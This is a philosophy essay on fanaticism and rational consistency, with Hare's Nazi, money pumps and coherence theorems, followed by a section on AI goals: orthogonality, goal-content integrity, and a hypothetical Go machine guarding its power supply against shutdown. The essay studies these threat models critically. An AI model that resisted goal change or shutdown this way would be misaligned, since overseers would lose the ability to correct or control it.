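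A value is fragile if, for the person who holds it, other people's disagreement damages the value itself. Suppose a man opposes same-sex marriage although he doesn't expect it to prevent any traditional weddings. He thinks that traditional marriage becomes less sacred if the law gives the same name to anything else. By contrast, a woman who cares about the environment has an ordinary reason to want other people to care about it, since she can't protect it alone.

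These features reinforce one another. If a man's sense of who he is depends on a value, and dissent damages that value, then dissent is an attack on him. He also thinks argument won't move his opponents, since it would never move him, so he sees them as people to suppress rather than reason with. Katsafanas claims that this disposes him to violence, but doesn't claim that violence must follow.

The content of the value hardly matters to some fanatics. In 2017 Devon Arthurs, a young American neo-Nazi, converted to a violent form of Islam and confessed to killing his two neo-Nazi roommates. He seems to have needed some absolute cause more than he needed any particular one. Hare's Nazi is different, because he would never exchange his ideal for another.

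Katsafanas's later paper *What's so bad about fanaticism?* (2024) separates fanaticism from devotion. A devoted person also has a commitment that no argument would dislodge, and may build her life around it, but she can live alongside people who don't share it. Katsafanas compares two lovers. Both put the beloved first and would make sacrifices for her, but one feels threatened whenever somebody fails to regard her as the finest woman alive. Katsafanas locates the vice in this exaggerated sense of threat.

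Tanesini argues against Katsafanas that fanaticism need not be a rational failing. On this view, fanatics choose their values through emotion or on someone else's word rather than through reflection, and feel that those values are in danger of becoming unintelligible. Most people also acquire many of their values, including many of their best ones, from emotion and upbringing.

### Cassam's perverted ideals

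Quassim Cassam, a British philosopher, thinks an account of the fanatic's attitude must include what the attitude is about. He notes that Hare changed his mind about this. In 1963 Hare described fanatics as propagating "perverted ideals", but in 1981 he wrote that people can be fanatical about sound opinions, because it is their attitude that makes them fanatics. Cassam prefers the earlier view. His fanatic has unwarranted contempt for other people's ideals and interests, and tramples on them for a morally objectionable ideal. He is also wrongly certain of that ideal and will sacrifice himself for it, unlike a mere bully, who tramples on others but won't give up anything himself.

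Cassam also thinks that fanatics regard every compromise as a betrayal. He borrows from the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit, who called a compromise rotten if it establishes or maintains an inhuman regime. A person of principle refuses rotten compromises but accepts many others, especially for the sake of peace, whereas a fanatic thinks all compromises are rotten.

Cassam's *Extremism* (2022) places fanaticism within a wider theory. According to *Analysing Extremism* (2023), the theory distinguishes extreme ideologies, extreme methods and an extremist mindset, and Cassam uses the mindset to explain why individuals turn to extreme methods. The distinction is useful because the three can occur separately. For example, someone can hold an extreme ideology and never act on it.

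Cassam's best argument for including content is that some ideals dictate how people must pursue them. Being a Nazi involves being willing to trample on other people's interests, whereas a liberal can't favour forcing liberalism on people. Katsafanas makes a similar point. Someone who wholeheartedly treats freedom from coercion as sacred can't comfortably coerce others into accepting it, and so will either stop short of fanaticism or find their commitments in tension.

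Consistency can restrain a would-be fanatic whose ideal is freedom, because his methods would violate that ideal, but it does not restrain the Nazi, whose methods suit his ideal.

### Fanatics with good causes

The two philosophers disagree about whether someone with admirable ends could be a fanatic, and they use the American campaign against slavery as their example. Some abolitionists proudly accepted the label "fanatic". Cassam replies that William Lloyd Garrison, one of the most uncompromising abolitionists, was a radical rather than a fanatic. Garrison admitted he was unsure of some of his opinions, invited people to change his mind, rejected force, and believed that even slaveholders had consciences he could reach. He demanded immediate emancipation partly as a tactic, since extreme demands can win larger concessions.

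John Brown is a harder case. In 1856 he and his sons used swords to kill five supporters of slavery, and in 1859 he led a raid on the federal armory at Harpers Ferry, hoping to start an uprising that would free the slaves. Katsafanas thinks Brown was probably a fanatic, though his cause was just. He asks why, if two people are psychologically alike but one has a good end and the other a bad one, we should call only one of them a fanatic. We use the same word for stubbornness whether the cause is good or bad.

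Katsafanas seems right that admirable ends don't protect anyone from fanaticism. A campaigner against slavery could need the cause to keep his sense of self intact, and could treat every ally who disagreed about tactics as a traitor. But John Brown is doubtful evidence of this. Katsafanas points out that Brown's contemporaries called him mad and obsessive, and that he thought he was an instrument of Providence. None of this shows that Brown felt threatened by mere disagreement, and slavery was not an exaggerated threat. On Katsafanas's account, Brown may have been a devoted man who did some terrible things. Katsafanas says his argument doesn't depend on the example.

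Heather Battaly, a philosopher who regards fanaticism as neutral in itself, argues that it can be a virtue in people who fight oppression. Katsafanas replies that devotion would bring the same benefits without the intolerance. He also warns that a movement with an exaggerated sense of threat can easily become oppressive itself, as the French Revolution did in the Terror. He concedes that Battaly could answer him by showing that fanatics achieve things that devoted people can't.

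### Must Hare's fanatic be fragile?

Hare defined the fanatic by what he would accept for himself, which implies very little about his temperament. A Nazi could meet this definition without belonging to a party or needing comrades. Disagreement might not trouble him, because he thinks his opponents are simply mistaken, as people often are. He might read their books, consider their objections and be willing to give up his ideal if he found a good objection. If he hasn't found one, he is still a fanatic in Hare's sense as long as he would go to the camp himself if he turned out to be a Jew.

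This man is a fanatic in Hare's 1963 sense. He isn't one on Katsafanas's account, since he has neither a fragile self nor a group, and he doesn't insulate his ideal from argument. Cassam treats fanaticism as a matter of degree and could call him a partial case, because he has a perverted ideal and is willing to sacrifice himself and others, but doesn't have a closed mind. Cassam could therefore condemn him mostly for the content of his ideal.

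Such people may be very rare. The fanatics who have done the most harm probably resemble those Katsafanas and Cassam describe more closely, and Katsafanas concludes from this that we have to change people's characters and not only their ends. But the calm Nazi has no fragility to treat, and a therapist who cured an anxious Nazi of his fragility but left his ideal alone might produce a calm Nazi.

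## What counts as consistent preference

Most philosophers who argue about Hare's Nazi grant that the Nazi could be consistent. They assume that we can tell whether someone's preferences are consistent without first deciding what is worth preferring. Decision theorists have the most exact account of consistent preference, but some philosophers and economists doubt that even this account is purely formal.

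### Transitivity, completeness and the money pump

Two of the basic requirements in decision theory are:

- Transitivity: if someone prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Completeness: for any two options, she either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern added two requirements about gambles, called independence and continuity. They proved that if someone's preferences satisfy all four, we can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. In other words, she acts as if she were maximizing expected utility.

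The usual argument for transitivity is that circular rankings like Nora's expose people to a money pump. Suppose Lena owns a violin and would pay up to £80 to exchange a violin for a viola, £60 to exchange a viola for a cello, and £70 to exchange a cello for a violin. A dealer charges her £50 for each exchange. After three exchanges she has her violin back and is £150 poorer, and after ten such rounds she will have paid £1,500.

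Lena can escape by reversing any one of her three preferences. Three instruments make three pairs, so there are eight possible patterns of strict preference, of which two are circular and six are transitive. Each instrument comes first in two of those six. With ten options, only about one pattern in ten million is transitive, but each option still comes first in a tenth of the transitive ones. Transitivity can therefore rule out nearly all patterns of preference without counting against any single end. If the options are a persecution, a truce and an amnesty, a fanatic can rank the persecution first without violating transitivity, just as Lena can rank the cello first.

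Completeness may be easier for a fanatic to satisfy than for other people, because his one overriding end leaves him fewer hard comparisons to make. Someone who cares about her work, her children and her country often can't say how she would rank them.

An absolute fanatic could violate continuity. Roughly, continuity requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefer some gamble between A and C to getting B for certain, even if the chance of C has to be tiny. Suppose a Nazi would most like a racially pure society in which he survives, would next like one that requires his death, and would least like to survive without one. Continuity requires him to accept some risk to his ideal, however small, to save his life. If he would accept no risk at all, he violates it.

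But the fanatic can easily satisfy continuity. If he cares about his ideal a billion times as much as about his life, he satisfies it by accepting any risk to the ideal below one in a billion in order to save his life, and his victims are no safer. It is also doubtful that rationality requires continuity. A mother who would not accept the slightest risk to her child for a sum of money violates continuity too, and few people would call her irrational.

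### Maurice and the mountains

The dealer's trick works only if the violin Lena gets back is the same option as the one she gave up. The two violins obviously seem to be the same option, but *Can a Humean be moderate?* (Broome 1993) describes a man for whom the corresponding assumption is false.

Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But if the choice is between home and the mountains, he prefers the mountains, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences go round in a circle like Lena's, but he can explain them sensibly.

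His explanation suggests that he has four options and not three, because staying at home after turning down the mountains differs from simply staying at home. From best to worst, he ranks them as follows:

1. home, without having turned down the mountains
2. Rome
3. mountaineering
4. home, having turned down the mountains

This ranking is transitive, and it protects him from a money pump. If he has booked a mountaineering trip, a travel agent can charge him £50 to change it to Rome. But he won't pay another £50 to stay home instead, because he has now turned down the mountains and would feel like a coward.

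Unfortunately, anyone can use the same defence. Filipović (2024) sets out the general method in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, we can divide A into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C". Ranking the first above B and the second below C removes the circle.

Filipović considers Herb, an investor whose only objective is a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying certain shares when certain others are on offer. Herb seems plainly irrational, but if he may count "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" as a separate option, his preferences are transitive. If everyone may distinguish options this way, transitivity rules out no preferences.

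Broome therefore argued that we have to limit which differences count. We might treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we might let people distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, but require them to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in such a way. Both rules forbid some preferences whatever else a person wants, which a moderate Humean says rationality can't do. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, quotes Broome's verdict that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean". An extreme Humean accepts any pattern of preferences. Kantians face a similar choice about how people may word their maxims.

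Two outcomes might be alike except that a person of Jewish descent dies in one and a person of some other descent dies in the other. A rule requiring indifference between them would give the fanatic's critic grounds to call the Nazi irrational. If Broome is right, the Nazi couldn't reject this rule merely because it is substantive, since without some substantive rule we couldn't call Herb irrational either.

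However, he could propose a different rule, under which descent matters and Herb's feelings about car companies don't. Transitivity gives no reason to prefer either rule, so the critic still has to show that descent makes no difference to the value of a life.

For Broome, a difference counts if it affects how good an outcome is. Filipović doubts that this can settle disputed cases. Suppose Maurice prefers the mountains to home because at home he would watch a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. To know whether the silly feeling counts, we need to know whether it makes staying at home worse. But according to Filipović, we can't know that until we know whether Maurice may rationally treat the two ways of staying at home as different. This seems too pessimistic about Maurice, since feeling silly is unpleasant, which is a fair reason to think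 the evening would be worse. The problem is bigger with the Nazi, because he disputes nearly everything the critic would say about what makes an outcome worse.

### Sen on choices without reasons

Economists often study consistency through choices, because choices are easier to observe than wants. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) gives the example of a man who picks apple pie over brownies, but switches to brownies when he hears that there is also chocolate mousse. The switch looks irrational, because an option he doesn't choose changes his choice between the other two. But perhaps he reasons that a kitchen that makes its own mousse probably makes good brownies too.

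Sen (1993) argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that the idea of judging the consistency of choices by themselves is "essentially confused". In his view, we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

In one of Sen's examples, which Mamou retells, a host offers a guest two pieces of fruit and will eat whichever one is left. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But if the host offers both apples, the guest politely takes the small one. These choices are circular if we record only the fruit, but they make sense once we know that the guest doesn't want to take the bigger of two apples.

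Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, responded with what they call norm-conditional rationalizability, which includes the norm in the test. This preserves much of the economists' method but supports Sen's main point, because somebody has to specify the norm before the test can begin.

Sen's argument makes it harder to show from a fanatic's behavior alone that he is inconsistent. An official who deports strangers of a certain descent but spares a childhood friend of the same descent may be following a rule that exempts people he grew up with. He is inconsistent only if he also holds that everyone of that descent must be deported. By the same argument, a regime's thoroughness in carrying out its policies doesn't prove that its values are coherent.

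Judgements can still conflict, despite Sen's argument. Hare always started from the fanatic's judgement about what ought to happen, and "all of them must go" conflicts with "he may stay" whatever anyone chooses.

### How any behaviour can maximize utility

If there is no limit on how finely we may distinguish outcomes, we can describe any behaviour whatever as perfectly coherent. Let a history be a complete record of everything that happens to an agent and everything the agent does. Now define a utility function u over histories:

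- u(h) = 1 if, at every point in history h, the agent does what this agent would in fact do there.
- u(h) = 0 otherwise.

The agent always does what it would in fact do, so it is certain to get a utility of 1, and no other action could get more. The ranking is complete and transitive because it only sorts histories into two classes.

Lena can use this construction too. It assigns a utility of 1 to the history in which she pays the dealer £150 to get her own violin back, and 0 to any history in which she keeps her money, so on this description she gets exactly what she wants by paying him.

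We can construct a utility function from a list of what a person does, and that person will then count as maximizing it. This is true of the fanatic, but also of the official who can't decide whether to spare his friend and of a man who changes his ideal every hour, so the fanatic deserves no credit for it. The function doesn't show what any of them wants, because we built it from their behaviour. If consistency meant only that some utility function fits a person's behaviour, everyone would be consistent, whatever their ends and however they behaved.

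### The dispute over coherence theorems

Writers on AI have argued about this construction because it bears on a popular argument about advanced AI. In that argument, an advanced AI system would not waste things it values, so it would act as if it were maximizing expected utility, and would therefore pursue goals in a single-minded and possibly dangerous way. In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah objected to the last step. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains, any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above every other. Coherence therefore doesn't imply that a system pursues goals in any ordinary sense.

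*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but argues that it overlooks an important connection between coherence and pursuing goals. Grace (2021) also disagrees with Shah, arguing in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence arguments do imply some pressure toward such behavior. Other defenders of the original argument say that if developers train AI systems by rewarding results, a system that pays for a series of trades that leaves it where it started will score badly, and training will tend to remove the habit.

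This last reply is convincing about many real systems, and Shah allows that developers may well build systems that pursue goals. He argues only that this doesn't follow from the mathematics alone. We also need the premise that the agent cares about results and not about how it reaches them. The dealer's pump depends on the same premise, because Lena has lost something only if she cares about her money and her instrument and not about having made the exchanges.

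The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), disputes an earlier step in the argument. Writers on AI had often claimed that certain theorems prove that an agent who can't be described as maximizing expected utility will sometimes choose a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in a way the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley found that none of the theorems they cited proves this claim. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, for instance, proved what follows if an agent satisfies their four requirements, but not that an agent who violates them will lose anything.

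The money-pump arguments meant to fill this gap rely on further assumptions. Thornley focuses on completeness. Suppose a woman has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. If she still prefers neither, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

A dealer might try to exploit this. She starts with the egg and a dollar, and he offers her the album in exchange. She doesn't prefer the egg and dollar to the album, so she may accept. He then offers her the egg alone for the album, and she may accept that too. If she makes both trades, she ends up a dollar poorer, although she never acted against any of her preferences.

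She can protect herself by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She has given up the egg and the dollar, so she won't accept the egg alone, and she keeps the album. Thornley shows that this policy never requires her to act against her preferences, as long as her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming, and she plans ahead.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has a stronger money pump argument for completeness, but it assumes that options someone can no longer get don't affect whether her present choice is rational, and under Thornley's policy they do. This disagreement is much like the one about Maurice, because it is about whether the egg is the same option for a woman who has just given up the egg plus a dollar.

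One critic objected in the comments that the theorems are clearly about coherence, whatever Thornley calls them. Thornley replied that he would agree under a looser definition, but that the claim about dominated strategies would still be unproved. His reply seems right, and the only remaining disagreement is about his title.

Whether rational preferences can be incomplete matters most for a half-hearted fanatic, who can't rank his ideal against his daughter's life. If they can, being torn doesn't by itself make him inconsistent. Hare's fanatic isn't torn, so he doesn't need this defense.

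### Letting the agent's own desires decide

The Humean has a good reply to Broome, which is that the agent's own desires can settle which differences matter. James Dreier defends such a view in *Rational preference* (1996). In a passage Mamou quotes, Dreier suggests asking Maurice whether he cares that the alternative to mountaineering is staying at home. If he does, he may count the two ways of staying at home as different options. His preferences are irrational if he hadn't noticed that they were circular, or had noticed and didn't care about the difference.

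Given his answer, Maurice should also prefer staying at home, as it would be if Rome were the only alternative, to going mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because if mountaineering is available, staying at home means turning it down. But he can still say which he would prefer.

Mamou objects with the case of Mauricette, whose preferences form the same circle for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome because being in Italy when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She doesn't share the further preference that cleared Maurice of inconsistency, yet she seems just as reasonable. Dreier could answer that we have asked her about the wrong pair, since she cares about the relation between Rome and home. Mamou replies that people would then have to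 check every comparison of this kind before they could call themselves rational. That would be a lot of work in a complicated choice, but people need to do it only when their preferences look circular, and they usually know why they prefer one thing to another.

Mamou defends the moderate Humean differently. On this view, decision theorists start by assuming that their description of a choice includes everything relevant to the agent. They can then test the preferences for consistency, but whether the description is right is a question for some other theory. Filipović would instead stop dividing outcomes so finely and accept that transitivity is required in some kinds of decision but not all.

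Dreier's approach is the most useful of these against ordinary bigots. It shows that Herb is inconsistent, because he cares only about his return and so, by his own account, doesn't care which other shares were on offer. It also shows that an official is inconsistent if he says that only descent matters and then spares his friend. But it can't show inconsistency in anyone who sincerely cares about the difference he relies on. Hare's Nazi cares about descent more than about anything else, so on Dreier's test he can distinguish people by descent and still have consistent preferences.

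### Formal and substantive principles

Broome and Dreier both assume that we can tell a formal principle from a substantive one. Smith (2009) doubts this in *Desires, values, reasons, and the dualism of practical reason*. Considering Parfit's man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays, Smith concludes, in a passage that Petersen quotes, that there is no clear distinction between theories with "merely procedural principles" and theories that add substantive ones.

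To apply a principle such as "Don't treat two pains differently because of an arbitrary difference between them" to Parfit's man, we have to decide that a pain's falling on a Tuesday is an arbitrary difference. That decision looks like a judgement about what matters, even though the principle itself looks formal, since it names nothing in particular to want or avoid.

Some principles are much more formal than others. Once we have specified the options, we can check for circular preferences without knowing whether any of them is good, whereas nobody could apply "Prevent agony" without caring what happens to people. Smith's conclusion makes it harder for a Humean to draw an exact line between coherence and substance, but the two can still be distinguished.

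The boundary of consistency is unclear, so a critic might say that the Nazi is inconsistent because he violates a rule against arbitrary distinctions. The Nazi will reply that descent is the least arbitrary distinction there is. He is wrong, but whether or not we call his mistake an inconsistency, the critic has to show it by arguing that descent doesn't affect how much a person's life or suffering matters.

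## Agents that reason about their own goals

Hare questioned the fanatic from outside, as Korsgaard questioned the Mafioso. But people also examine their own ends, and sometimes they give one up because it doesn't fit with the rest of what they care about. If such reflection always led away from cruelty, a fanatic who thought hard enough would stop being one. Philosophers have discussed this idea mostly in connection with artificial intelligence, because someone may build a machine that thinks far better than any person, and it matters a great deal whether its goals would be better too.

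### Any goal with any intelligence

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The name comes from picturing intelligence and goals as the axes of a graph, at right angles to each other, with a possible agent at nearly every point. A highly intelligent machine's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

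In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong uses the rough test that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. A machine that ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances has that as one of its goals. We can apply this test without deciding whether the machine has feelings. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

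The orthogonality thesis resembles Hume's view but claims less. Hume thought that beliefs can't move anyone without a desire. If he was right, a machine could learn every fact without acquiring a new end. Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong and the belief that cruelty is wrong can motivate by itself. An agent might have some other desire strong enough to override that belief, plan superbly without ever forming it, or have a mind so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire.

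Hume said that no preference is contrary to reason, and Bostrom takes no position on that. A man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays may be irrational, as Parfit thought, and still be an excellent planner. Parfit could therefore have accepted the orthogonality thesis while holding that agony gives every agent a reason to prevent it, since a very clever machine might not respond to that reason.

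The thesis is about which agents are possible. Bostrom notes that it doesn't imply engineers could easily give a machine any goal they chose. It also doesn't establish which goals are likely.

### Why an agent would keep its goals

If a machine that wants to make paperclips considers changing its goal, it has a reason to prevent the change, because it will probably make more paperclips if it keeps the goal. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity and thinks it applies to most final goals, because the reason comes from the goal itself. Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, compares it to wanting one's football team to win. A player who stopped wanting this might join the other side, which would be bad for the team he supports now.

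A fanatic who regards changing his mind as corruption is protecting his ends, and many decent people do the same. A father who loves his children would refuse a pill that made him indifferent to them, even if he would be happier afterwards. Whether it is wrong to protect an end depends on what the end is.

Bostrom allows that an agent may sometimes change its final goals. If other agents can see a machine's goals, it may adopt keeping its promises as a final goal so that they will trust it. An agent may also have the goal of becoming compassionate, or may drop part of a goal that takes up a lot of storage and rarely matters. People who decide to have a child often expect to love the child for its own sake, even if they don't much like children now.

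People may also revise their ends to make them more consistent. But Bostrom sees no general reason for an agent to remove every incoherence. Someone whose beliefs break the rules of probability can lose money to a clever bookmaker, but an agent that never bets, or never meets such a bookmaker, may lose very little. The same seems true of incoherent preferences. An agent that values coherence only as a means will fix the inconsistencies that interfere with its goals and may leave the others alone.

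Goal preservation may also be less useful for predicting behaviour than it seems. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, imagines giving an agent a random ranking of outcomes and asks what it would have reason to pursue. Some things, such as power, are useful for most rankings. But Tarsney proves that no such all-purpose goal ranks every pair of options an agent might face, so in many situations we would need to know what the agent ultimately wants to predict what it will do. Tarsney expects predictions based on all-purpose goals to be better for agents with a good chance of gaining almost absolute power.

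### A narrower thesis

Armstrong points out that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wanted to be much less intelligent would not stay intelligent for long, and an agent whose goal took five planets' worth of material to write down could not function. He therefore defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal isn't too complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence.

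In his main argument, Armstrong asks what would follow if such an agent could not have some goal G. A society with a million years, vast resources and a strong motive to build an efficient machine with goal G would have to fail. So would every alien society and every process of training or evolution. A rich society that badly wanted G could not pursue it effectively itself. Armstrong thinks this last consequence conflicts with everything we know about human nature, and it plainly does when G is cruel.

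He also describes a way to build such a machine. A person with a gun to his head may work hard at whatever the gunman wants without becoming any less intelligent. A programmer could put both roles into one machine, with a simple part that measures progress towards G and punishes a clever part for falling short.

People disagree about whether the history of science links intelligence to moral insight. Armstrong lists scientists of very different moral character, including Philipp Lenard, a physicist who supported the Nazis, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's wartime experiments on prisoners. Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's contrary observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis and that most outstanding researchers soon left Germany and Austria. This observation is weak evidence that intelligence brings moral insight, because the regime drove many of those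 researchers out for being Jewish. A few brilliant and wicked people are enough to show that the combination is possible, even if it is uncommon.

Some writers expect all highly intelligent machines to converge on one morality. According to Armstrong, one of them relies on Gewirth's argument that every agent must respect other agents' freedom and well-being. In reply, Armstrong quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. He also argues that designers with an immoral goal would do everything they could to stop their machines from drifting towards morality, and that convergence requires all of them to fail.

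The joke counters the idea that skill alone makes a machine moral. It is less effective against people who expect convergence only from machines that can reason about any subject, since a chess program can reason only about chess. Armstrong is more cautious than the joke suggests. He finds it harder to rule out that some kinds of goal are out of reach for any superintelligence people could design, and he doesn't claim to have proved his thesis for machines we could build.

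### From coherence to ethics

Petersen tries to show, from premises that Bostrom accepts, that a superintelligence might reason its way to ethics. He starts with the difficulty of specifying a goal. To define "maximize paperclips", programmers would have to say whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy that they snap in use. They would also have to say whether a clip counts if the machine has turned all the paper, and everyone who might have used it, into more clips. Justice or happiness would be far harder to define. Because nobody could answer all such questions in advance, the machine would have to learn what its goal was.

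It is hard to see how anything could learn a final goal. If a machine changes its goal for a reason, it must be using some further standard, and that standard was its real final goal all along. If it changes its goal for no reason, the change is arbitrary and it hasn't learned anything. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma.

People do seem to learn what to want. Ebenezer Scrooge stops caring about money and starts caring about good cheer, and we think he has improved. We could say that he found a better way to get the happiness he always wanted, or that he discovered what he really wanted. "Happiness" is so vague that it makes little difference which we say. Petersen therefore adopts specificationism, the view that practical reasoning partly consists in making vague ends more definite. He proposes overall coherence as the standard, so the machine looks for the version of its goal that best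 fits its beliefs and the available ways of achieving it. He thinks coherence can guide this search but is too formal to count as a further goal.

An agent also has to be coherent over time. Hortense, who plots against her Tuesday self, fails to treat herself as one agent. With computer programs, it may be unclear which later program is the same agent, because programs can copy themselves, swap memories and merge. Bostrom suggests that we might identify such agents by the goals that persist through these changes. Petersen infers that a coherent machine would treat any descendant that carried on its goal much as it treats its own future self.

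Petersen then applies the argument to the machine's own designers. The machine aims its successors at its own goals, and it can see that its human designers aimed it at theirs. To find out what its goal is, it should ask what they wanted, which was presumably paperclips that people could use. If the designer was a mad scientist taking revenge on the owner of an office supply store, the machine would notice that the scientist's goals also grew out of other people's. It would find no sharp line between the scientist's goals and everyone else's, so it would look for the most coherent way to combine them all. Petersen thinks this is plausibly ethical reasoning.

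He gives about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical. His argument makes an exception for simple goals. If programmers could specify a paperclip exactly, down to its alloy and dimensions, the machine would have nothing to learn and could be as dangerous as Bostrom fears.

### The argument applied to a cruel machine

Suppose somebody builds a machine that, like Gibbard's coherent Caligula, aims to maximize suffering. This goal is vague, so the machine has to decide whether shrimp suffer and whether one person's agony counts for more than a thousand headaches. Coherence would help it answer these questions, just as it would help a doctor decide whose pain to treat first. That would make the machine's goal more precise without making it kinder.

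Petersen could reply that the machine must also consult its predecessors, most of whom hated suffering. But their wishes matter to the machine only if its goal is to fulfil them. Otherwise they just explain how it came to exist. Natural selection shaped people to reproduce by making food, sex and caring for the young rewarding, but in *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) denies that reproduction is therefore our one true final goal. Someone who understands evolution and decides not to have children is not incoherent. Likewise, the cruel machine can understand what its designers wanted and coherently decide not to do it.

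Blurring the distinction between oneself and others seriously challenges an egoist, who cares about his own future pain and needs some reason to ignore other people's. But it doesn't constrain a Caligula who counts all suffering alike, or Hare's fanatic, because both already ignore that distinction.

Even a machine that took account of everybody's goals would have to decide how much weight to give each one. Petersen's example is Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist who had to choose between jobs at Harvard and Columbia. In Petersen's invented scores, Harvard gets 7 for research, 8 for comfort and 4 for culture, and Columbia gets 5, 6 and 9. Columbia wins 20 to 19 if we add these up. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, Harvard wins 67 to 61, and with weights of 3, 3 and 4, Columbia wins 69 to 61. All three methods are consistent, but so is a machine that gives its own cruelty a weight of a million and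 each victim's wishes a weight of one.

Petersen thinks that some ways of combining our aims really are better than others, and that this is why we agonize over such choices. That is plausible for Raiffa's choice between two universities, since his life might go better at one than at the other. But someone who calls the cruel machine's weights bad is thinking of its victims, whose wishes the machine gives almost no weight.

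Petersen partly accepts this in the 2020 paper, writing that an agent can't pursue coherence purely for its own sake, because coherence has to satisfy demands the agent already has. He proposes that designers give a machine several simple aims, chosen so that they combine into something humane. This seems better than waiting for ethics to emerge, but it relies on the designers' choice of aims. He also warns of "thinkful wishing", in which an agent makes its desires fit the world by wanting whatever is easy to get. Such a machine would be very coherent, but its goals could be worthless.

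### Would a wiser machine question its goal?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to the way Bostrom and others use the orthogonality thesis. The usual argument for thinking that AI might wipe out humanity has two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

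Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think that "intelligence" means something different in each. A machine could escape human control only if it had general intelligence, like a person's but greater. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill in pursuing a given goal. If the word has two meanings, the conclusion doesn't follow.

Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Writers on AI risk suppose that it could think, "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and then protect its power supply, which requires it to reason about more than the game. Müller and Cannon ask why such a machine could not also think that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones. People have such thoughts and sometimes act on them, so a machine with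 greater general intelligence should be able to as well.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that the machine could reflect on its goal, but asks what standard it would use. While it reflects, it still wants paperclips. So it will judge a switch to protecting ecosystems by whether the switch would lead to more paperclips, and will nearly always keep its present goal.

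Häggström describes an exception, in which a paperclip maximizer would choose to change its own goal. A more powerful machine threatens to destroy the maximizer, and then every paperclip it finds, unless the maximizer rewrites its goal so that it no longer values paperclips. If the maximizer complies, the stronger machine will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. Complying leads to more paperclips, so the maximizer rewrites its goal.

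He also distinguishes being able to consider a sentence from being able to conclude that it is true. The Go machine can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but because the machine is intelligent, it won't conclude that the moon is. It can also consider "Killing all humans has negative utility". If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, that sentence is false too, as long as the killing doesn't change the number of wins.

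The point about standards is good, because Müller and Cannon show that a general intelligence could question its goal, but not that it would judge the goal inadequate. The calm Nazi also reflects on his ideal and keeps it. The point about green cheese is weaker, because the machine could understand what people mean when they call killing bad, and agree that it is bad in that sense, but still not care.

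Häggström accepts that his reply would fail if there were an objectively correct morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover it, and anyone who knew it would act on it. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He also admits that his defence is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal, which the Tall Order would make impossible for immoral goals.

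Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but doesn't rule it out, so he concludes that it lowers the risk without removing it. For example, if the risk would be 10 per cent without the Tall Order, and there were a 30 per cent chance that the Tall Order was true and would keep us safe, the overall risk would be 7 per cent. But the Tall Order might not keep us safe even if it were true. Häggström points out that if pleasure were all that mattered, a perfectly moral machine might replace human beings with something that felt more pleasure per kilogram.

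Müller and Cannon think that a very capable machine with only instrumental intelligence could still do enormous damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Knowing what is right and caring about it

Dung replies to people who think a superintelligence would have to be moral. He grants that it might answer moral questions better than anyone and write the best papers in ethics. But the orthogonality thesis is about what an agent wants, and a superintelligence might not want to do what it knows is right. If its only final goal is to make paperclips, moral knowledge gives it no reason to change that goal except in unusual cases.

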